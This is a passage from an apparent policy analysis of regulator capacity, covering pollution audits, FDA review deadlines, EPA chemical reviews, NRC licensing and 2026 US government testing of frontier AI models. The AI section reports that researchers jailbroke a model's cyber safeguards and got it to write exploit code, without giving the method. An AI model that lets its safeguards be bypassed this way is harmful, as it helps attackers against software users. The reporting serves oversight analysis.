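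Ordinary understaffing would probably not have as large an effect. The district lost almost all its supervisors, just after the thrifts had gained new freedoms and while many of them had little of their owners' money left to lose. A district that lost a tenth of its supervisors might have seen almost no change. Still, the study shows a harm that a count of mistaken approvals would miss. If the hypothetical office of ten reviewers became known for shallow reviews, more than four of the next forty products might be dangerous.

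### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

Regulators often rely on private auditors to make up for a lack of staff. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board is responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor had to visit in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the results to the board.

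The plants chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the court had barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board distrusted the reports and mostly gave them only a formal review.

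Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
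- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

Late in the second year the engineers also took readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

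The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the fund paid them than when the plant did. They could measure and report pollution accurately, so their skill and character were not the main problem.

Six months after the last audit, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, probably because accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of the cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of those where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

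Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus mattered. Assigning auditors at random would probably achieve little if nobody checked their readings, since a plant could still bribe the auditor it was given. The experiment also ended after two years, and the engineers who checked the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. A tentative estimate puts the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

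Boeing's authorised representatives on the 737 MAX had a similar conflict of interest. The Gujarat results suggest that who pays the auditors and who checks their work can matter as much as whom a company appoints.

### More inspections, poorly aimed

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). It increased capacity directly by giving some plants extra visits from the board's own inspectors. The board had to assign these visits at random, and the plants that received them improved their compliance only slightly.

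The board normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten inspections. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Most of the random visits went to plants clean enough to have little to fear from the board's penalties.

The audit reform changed behaviour more than extra random inspections did because it improved what the board knew about every plant, including the few it was willing to punish severely. An extra inspection helped only if the inspector happened to arrive at one of those few. The difference appears more in pollution levels than in compliance, because the worst plants could cut their pollution a good deal and still exceed the limits. The audit reform raised the share of readings within the limits by less than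 three percentage points, which could have been chance.

The board's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Until a regulator knows which firms are the worst, these results favour hiring people who improve its choice of targets over hiring more inspectors.

### A few large AI developers

The patent results are averages over more than a million applications, and a licensing body for frontier AI models would make far fewer decisions. The results also depend on a law that makes it harder to refuse an application than to grant it. They should carry over to an AI licence that the reviewer must grant unless she can document a danger. If the developer must instead prove that its model is safe, a reviewer who has run out of time can refuse or ask for more evidence with little work.

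Decisions are also less predictable when an office has few reviewers and few cases. Frakes and Wasserman cite earlier studies in which a patent application's result depended largely on which examiner handled it. Strict and lenient examiners balance out over thousands of applications. But if three people decide on eight models a year, one departure could make a cautious office permissive.

The closest comparison in kind comes from large American banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks in different regions, where one is among the largest in its region, and so gets more attention from supervisors, and the other is not. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for close supervision of a few big firms.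 However, bank supervisors can draw on standard accounts and experience of many past failures, and an AI regulator would have much less of either.

Comparing staff per firm would be misleading. Ten reviewers for five developers is a higher ratio than one supervisor for three thrifts, but each developer may need far more review, since a small thrift mostly made property loans, while a large developer may train several models at once and change them after release. The savings-bank study is more useful as a warning about how firms respond to thin supervision. A developer that is racing its competitors and would bear only part of the losses from a serious accident has reasons to take more risk when nobody with the authority to stop it is watching.

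Evaluators whom an AI developer chooses and pays have the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors, and some proposals would assign them at random. This would be harder with AI because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each would expect to work with the same developers again. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, so an auditor could lose one client and find others. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they need time to learn a client's business. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputation, but that recent American experience shows this is not enough without a regulator's oversight.

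The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy in AI regulation. Engineers in Gujarat could sample the same outlet days later, with the same equipment, and compare the result with a numerical limit. Tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model are less standardised, and two competent evaluators may disagree about what a result means. A regulator could still have a second team rerun a sample of each evaluator's tests, if the developer is required to give that team the same access.

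None of these studies can measure political influence, because the ways they compare firms or reviewers filter it out. A leading AI developer could appeal to a regulator's senior managers, as Boeing did at the FAA, and a manager could still overrule the reviewers even if they had more time.

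## Drugs, chemicals and reactors: when overload causes delay

American drug law, unlike patent law, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. When the FDA was short of reviewers in the 1980s, applications waited for years. Until 2016 a new industrial chemical could enter the market if its regulator did nothing. Congress then reversed that rule, so the same programme can be compared before and after the change. Delays in approving nuclear reactors are harder to attribute to overload, because the regulator is comparatively well staffed and still has a reputation for slowness.

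### Drug reviews before 1992

In 1987 the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The agency said it had too few scientists to review new applications and clear its backlog. It estimated that each month of delay cost the manufacturer $10 million, and for some patients the wait could be fatal.

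*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003), a study of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, provides the best evidence that the staff shortage caused the delay. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. If staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The relationship cannot hold without limit, since at that rate 900 extra people would have reduced the 1987 median to zero, but its direction is what one would expect if a shortage of reviewers causes delay.

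Poor management made the staff shortage worse. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history published by the FDA, describes reviewers who picked up an application after it had waited for years, then put it aside while another group finished its part of the review. Only two officials in the drug centre could sign an approval. The agency treated meetings with companies as a privilege because it lacked the staff even for the required ones.

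Companies knew the FDA would not act quickly, so they submitted incomplete applications and finished them while they waited, which prolonged the delay. Some left blank pages for the results of studies that were still running, and later added studies on new uses of the drug. An application assembled this way could easily take six or seven years. Although a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, companies had little reason to submit complete applications early, because they expected them to sit unread.

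### Thalidomide, AIDS and the blame for each error

Under a 1938 law, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who had just joined the agency, received the application for the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies in Europe and Canada. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and required the FDA to approve each one before sale.

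Kelsey's case shows that a determined reviewer can prevent approval by default if she is allowed to demand more information. It also changed how the FDA weighed the risk of approving a harmful drug against the risk of delaying a useful one. According to Woodcock and Junod, it became a truism inside the agency that the public rewarded it only for caution, and that it took a risk only when it approved a drug. Patients who might have benefited from a delayed drug usually did not know its name. The electricity regulators in Leaver's study faced the opposite pressure.

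Critics complained about a "drug lag" between the United States and other countries, but the AIDS epidemic made delay much more visible. Protesters carried tombstones to the FDA's headquarters and pretended to die in front of it. Patients with a fatal disease were willing to accept more risk, and they could name the drugs they were waiting for. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman came to see slow reviews as harmful in themselves and blamed them partly on inadequate funding. The drug industry had wanted faster reviews for years, but its complaints carried more weight once patients made the same ones.

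### Fees in return for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications. The Congressional Research Service says the FDA had sought such fees for more than 20 years, but Woodcock and Junod say the agency repeatedly refused them from the 1950s until 1985. An internal study in 1983 had warned that the FDA would come to depend on the fees for its existence, and that companies would gain influence over reviews once they paid for a substantial part of them. Kennedy had feared the same thing.

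Gerald Mossinghoff, who led the drug manufacturers' association, broke the impasse. He had come from the patent office, whose entire funding came from applicants' fees. His members would pay fees if the money added to the FDA's public funding instead of replacing it and the agency spent it only on reviewing drugs and biological products. They also wanted deadlines for reviews. The first application fee was about $100,000, and the FDA thought a month's delay cost 100 times as much, so the industry would profit even if reviews became only slightly faster.

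The FDA agreed that by 1997 it would finish nine in ten reviews on time, which meant six months for a priority application and a year for a standard one. Priority applications were for drugs that promised a significant improvement in treatment. The goals were set out in letters from the FDA's commissioner, which the statute referred to without including the goals themselves. In 1997 a new agreement began to shorten the standard goal to ten months.

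The FDA insisted that the goals only set a date for a decision, which could be a refusal. If the agency missed the date, the company still had no right to sell the drug. The deadlines mattered because the FDA needed Congress to renew the fees every five years, and the jobs of the staff it had hired with the money depended on that renewal. The agency resisted industry pressure to hold individual reviewers accountable for lateness, so the goals applied to the FDA as a whole.

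Between 1993 and 2001 the number of staff assigned to drug and biologic reviews rose from about 1,300 to 2,300, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). Congressional Research Service figures show that approval times fell sharply.

| Year of approval | Median months, priority drugs | Median months, standard drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| 1995 | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
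| 2002 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| 2006 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

These times include the months a company spent answering the FDA's objections, so they can exceed the review goals even when every review finished on time. The 1993 figures also include many drugs that had waited in the old queue. The 2002 jump for priority drugs is based on only 11 approvals.

The staffing increase seems to explain most of the improvement. Daniel Carpenter, the 2003 study's lead author, told Outsourcing-Pharma that more staff had shortened reviews for several years before the 1992 law, and that his team found no further effect of the law on approval times. The study also found that the amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. That is reassuring about speed, but it doesn't show whether reviewers whose salaries come from the industry judge drugs differently.

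Company fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug and biologic reviews in 1993 and nearly half in 2001. The law required the agency to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, but its appropriations did not cover staff pay rises from 1994 to 2001. It therefore took money from other activities, such as regulating food and medical devices, and that work suffered. Company funding for one office can thus reduce an agency's capacity in another.

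The fees also did not solve the problem of keeping experienced staff. New reviewers took about two years to become productive, and companies then hired away some of the best for twice the pay. GAO also found that heavier workloads under the 1997 agreement might be reducing training and driving people out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) reported that the fees supported the salaries of more than 1,000 employees, so by then the agency could hardly have given up the fees.

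### Approvals just before the deadline

Faster reviews led to a dispute about safety. GAO calculated that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 1.56% of the drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% of those it approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that a few withdrawals could change these rates considerably. The objection was reasonable, because the rate rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. Companies also withdrew some drugs because doctors and patients had misused them, which a longer review might not have prevented.

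Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tried a better comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They looked only at drugs approved after the fees began, and compared those approved shortly before their deadlines with the rest. In their first results, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

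The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, presented the agency's criticisms in a letter that accompanied Carpenter's. A spokesperson said the FDA had not yet had a chance to review the revised analysis.

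The ratio between the two rates was nearly five before the correction and three after it. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed classifications could still matter.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month goal, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before the fees were introduced showed no such peak.

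When the deadline for standard drugs was twelve months, approvals bunched in the twelfth month. After 1997, when the goal became ten months, many more came in the tenth. The difficulty of the drugs cannot easily explain why the peak moved with the deadline. The increase in month ten was clear, but the drop after it was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

The team then compared outcomes for 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards. Approval within two months of the deadline was associated with 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and more safety alerts. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of these associations is better established than their size.

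One objection is that drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review and therefore reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for the disease a drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and in a further analysis they matched similar drugs. These methods cannot rule out a difference that reviewers saw in the file and the researchers did not. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems as those approved just before it. The main comparison does not settle this because it combines early and late approvals.

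One plausible mechanism is that reviewers rush the end of the review. They normally settle a drug's label, including its warnings and instructions for safe use, in the last weeks. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them hurry this work and left too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. The link between an approaching deadline and the lack of a committee meeting was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

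The study covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it cannot show that deadlines led the agency to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused. Some of the harm may have come from good drugs with inadequate warnings. Patients may also have gained more from faster access than they lost through rushed reviews, as the researchers acknowledge. The results do not show that the FDA rubber-stamped drugs, since it kept reviewing them and could still refuse approval.

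A deadline can undermine a rule that keeps drugs off the market until the regulator approves them. Congress and the companies can respond to missed deadlines when the fees are next renewed, so a reviewer in the last week of her allotted time has a reason to finish, even though the law lets the drug wait. After the deadline she has less reason to hurry, because the drug can no longer count towards the goal of reviewing nine in ten on time.

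The FDA began adhering less strictly to its drug-review deadlines in 2008, and the agreement under negotiation in 2026 would relax one of them further. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a draft for the five years from October 2027. Under the draft, if inspectors found a problem at the factory where a company planned to make a new drug, the company could meet with the FDA to discuss its repairs, and the agency could extend the deadline once, by three months. At present, such a problem can lead the FDA to refuse approval, followed by another round of review.

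The draft also calls for an outside assessment of missed deadlines and of refusals that better communication could have prevented. Treating those refusals as a problem is reasonable, but the assessment will be more useful if it also examines approvals that the FDA should have delayed. The FDA's existing fees expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them.

### The reversal of the default for new chemicals

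The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally gave new industrial chemicals an easier route to market. A manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before beginning production. The EPA could extend its review to 180 days, but if it took no action by the deadline, the manufacturer could begin production. The manufacturer submitted whatever safety data it already had and did not have to run new tests.

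GAO reported in 2005 that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals under this system, and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500. Only around 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so the EPA used computer models that predicted a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Its scientists may well have been right that most of the other 28,500 were harmless. But they had to decide quickly with little evidence, and a company could go ahead if the EPA did not act in time.

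The EPA did even less about chemicals already on the market, which it could restrict only if it proved a case against them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020) reports that the agency limited or banned five of these chemicals in the 40 years before 2016.

Congress amended the act in June 2016. A company may now begin production only after the EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. If the agency lacks enough information, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. The 90-day limit remains, but a company can no longer begin production just because the EPA misses it. The EPA must refund the company's fee and still make its finding, and the company must wait until it does.

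The EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time among the 1,163 reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. Bergeson & Campbell also report GAO's finding that between 53% and 90% of the reviews took 181 days or more, longer than the old law ever allowed. The chemical industry's trade association says some take a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

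| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA is late | Production may begin | The company waits and gets its fee back |
| Legal basis for production | No EPA action within the review period | A finding by the EPA |
| Recorded outcome | Action on about 3,500 of 32,000 chemicals by 2005 | Typically under 10% of reviews on time, 2017–2022 |
| Effect of a staff shortage | Less scrutiny before production | Longer wait before production |

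The EPA lacked staff. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributes missed deadlines partly to gaps in workforce planning, and the agency struggled to recruit and train the people it needed. Its inspector general later found that it had too few staff to complete new-chemical reviews on time. The EPA then drafted an improvement plan, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* criticises the plan for not identifying the resources it would require. Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* reports that in November 2025 the EPA had still not finished the workforce planning changes it had agreed to make.

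About 600 chemicals were awaiting an EPA decision in early 2017, roughly twice the usual number, partly because the 2016 law had restarted reviews already in progress. The agency announced that August that it had cleared the excess. But in May 2025 it reported 504 reviews past their legal deadline and said it would move more than 130 scientists and other specialists into its chemicals and pesticides office.

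The slowdown cannot all be attributed to the new default, because Congress also gave the EPA more work in 2016. The agency now has to consider reasonably foreseeable uses of a chemical that the company did not propose, and to write a finding for every notice. The same amendments ordered it to evaluate existing chemicals to a timetable. It finished the first step for the initial ten on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines. The EPA took on these duties just as the law stopped disposing of unfinished reviews automatically. The programme also had problems before 2016, and GAO has kept the EPA's work on toxic chemicals on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009.

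The default did change what happens when a review is late. If an overworked EPA reviewer never finished a review, the old law in effect allowed the chemical. Now her unfinished review holds the chemical up, and the company knows to blame her for the delay.

Complaints about delay can turn into pressure on staff. In 2021 several scientists in the EPA's new-chemicals division said that managers had pushed them to play down hazards to clear the backlog. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against some of them. These cases are evidence that an agency can be late with most of its decisions and still press its reviewers to be lenient. The Minerals Management Service similarly had both long queues and hasty approvals.

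The EPA's standard fee for a new-chemical notice rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in 2018 and to $37,000 in 2024. The FDA's larger fees paid for a lasting increase in reviewers, but the EPA missed most of its deadlines for years after the 2018 increase. Refunding fees for late reviews may make delays worse, because it takes money from an office whose main problem is a shortage of staff.

The EPA must reassess every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, and 799 cases were due by the end of September 2026. The agency has fallen behind, so older pesticides stay on the market without a new assessment, much as insolvent savings banks stayed open in the 1980s.

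### A well-staffed regulator that is still slow

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors. In 2024 it had about 2,800 employees and 94 operating reactors to oversee, or about 30 employees per reactor. That ratio overstates the staff available for reactors, because the agency also regulates fuel plants, nuclear waste and radioactive materials in hospitals. Even so, the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, which the Minerals Management Service could never have done on the offshore platforms it oversaw.

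The NRC's reviews of new designs have nevertheless taken years. Its staff spent 42 months on the technical review of NuScale's first small reactor before finishing their safety evaluation in August 2020. The design was unfamiliar, and the law forbids a company to build or operate a reactor without a licence. Reviewers also know that one serious accident would discredit the agency, as Three Mile Island did in 1979. A shortage of staff is a less obvious explanation for the delay.

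The way the NRC charges for reviews may add to the delay. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Applicants pay for reviewers' time by the hour, at about $318 in 2025, so a longer review brings in more money. A drug company pays a fixed application fee, so the FDA gains nothing by taking longer. There is no good evidence that NRC staff prolong reviews for the fees, but the arrangement gives managers little financial reason to finish quickly. In 2024 Congress cut the rate for developers of advanced reactors by about half.

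Applicants also cause some of the delay. In January 2022, after nearly two years, the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so the NRC could reject the application without proving that the reactor was dangerous.

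The rules are more generous to existing plants. If an operator applies to renew a licence at least five years before it expires, the old licence stays in force until the NRC decides. The second reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, ran for about five years past its licence's original 2013 expiry date while the review continued.

### The 2025 order and the "rubber stamp"

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to replace its flexible schedules with fixed deadlines. The agency would have at most 18 months to decide on building and operating a new reactor, and at most a year to decide on keeping an existing one running. It could extend these deadlines only if the applicant was at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the NRC could recover.

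Like the FDA's agreement, the order attached a financial penalty to lateness, but it did not make approval automatic after 18 months. The fee cap would correct the weakness in the NRC's charging system by stopping the agency from profiting from a long review. However, a reviewer who discovers a difficult problem in the seventeenth month could cost her agency money by pursuing it. The bunching of drug approvals suggests that mistakes become more likely near the deadline.

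A separate provision called for the NRC to consider only the new risks of civilian use when the Energy or Defense Department had already tested a design and found that it worked safely. This deference could save competent reviewers from repeating good work, but it is also a reason to worry, since both departments want the reactors built and the reviewers would have to trust tests they had not designed.

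E&E News reported in July 2025 that Seth Cohen, a representative of Trump's cost-cutting initiative, told the NRC's chairman and senior staff to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the two departments had tested. The report relied on three people with knowledge of the meeting. The order's text supports a milder reading, since it keeps an NRC review and lists the country's reputation for nuclear safety among its aims. Whatever Cohen meant, staff who heard the remark had reason to think a refusal would be unwelcome.

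They had other reasons as well. Trump had dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, in June without giving a cause. The order also required the NRC to cut staff overall, though it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Nearly 200 employees left between January and August, according to the *Financial Times*. That is about 7% of the workforce, a much smaller loss than the savings-bank supervisors suffered in 1983, but people with experience of reactor design are hard to replace.

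Reviews have become faster, though the improvement began before Trump's order. The NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor on 29 May 2025, six days after the order and 22 months after accepting the application. The staff already knew the earlier design. In December 2025 they finished the safety evaluation for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled, and the commission authorised construction in March 2026.

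TerraPower's review was a year old when the order appeared, so experience, early discussions with the company and pressure from above may all have contributed. The permit lets TerraPower build the plant, but the company still needs an operating licence to run it. By the time it applies, it will have spent billions of dollars on a reactor that the NRC could refuse to license.

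## United States testing and restriction of AI models in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier AI models that developers choose to share. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse to license a reactor, CAISI cannot stop a release, and nobody has to act on its findings. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of use for 18 days, and White House offices got OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models. CAISI tested models in both cases, but more senior officials made the decisions.

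### CAISI's money, staff and access

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

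Published accounts put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million a year. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The higher figure includes about $5 million from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. IFP wants a larger CAISI and estimates that even a minimal version needs $26 million a year, while one that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan needs $84 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

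IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a budget of $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. That is consistent with the unofficial figure of about 30 staff. The British government's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

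CAISI has a small but experienced staff. Transformer describes the agency's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service, by contrast, relied on oil companies to explain the equipment.

CAISI's access to models comes from agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Developers often gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed,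 so that testers could see what the models could do.

CAISI has better access than many regulators. The SEC's examiners mostly saw what Bernard Madoff chose to show them, while CAISI can run its own tests on the models it receives. But no law requires developers to share a model, wait for CAISI to finish testing it, or fix the problems it finds. Release is therefore permitted by default, even if CAISI's testing is late.

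### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. CAISI and its predecessor had existed for more than two years by then, but the government had no established way to get a tester's findings to the people who needed them.

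That month the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, after the new testing agreements were announced, the Commerce Department removed a section about them from its website without explanation.

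On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for testing before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

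The order does not mention CAISI. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the framework and to consult NIST, among other bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations rather than new money and leaves unclear who would do some of the technical work. It adds that the review could miss risks if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

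The order also included a disclaimer, which became important ten days later, that nothing in its section on frontier models was to be read as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The disclaimer limited only what that section authorised. A later section preserved every power that agencies already had by law, and the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

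### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

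At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Export-control law covers sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States as well as sending it abroad, so the directive also applied to some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

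The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

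Anthropic also disputed the danger. It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the Amazon technique had led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had then tested at least eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

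Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down the report, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with the report to test. The administration gave no demonstration to support its claim about "full cyber abilities". An Amazon spokesperson said the company does not share details of such discussions with governments. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of the technique, though officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

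The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who headed the department, apparently had less influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Its article argues for a stronger CAISI and relies partly on anonymous sources, but no official has cited a CAISI finding as the reason for the directive.

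### How the restrictions ended

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Nobody had set a deadline for a decision, but hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a product, and every day of delay was visible. The Food and Drug Administration came under similar pressure once AIDS patients could name the drugs they were waiting for.

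On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that a licence would "no longer be required" for them and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He removed the remaining controls on both models on 30 June.

The official basis was an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the evaluation concerned "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that a product reaches people who should not have it. CAISI's testers assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which is a related but different question.

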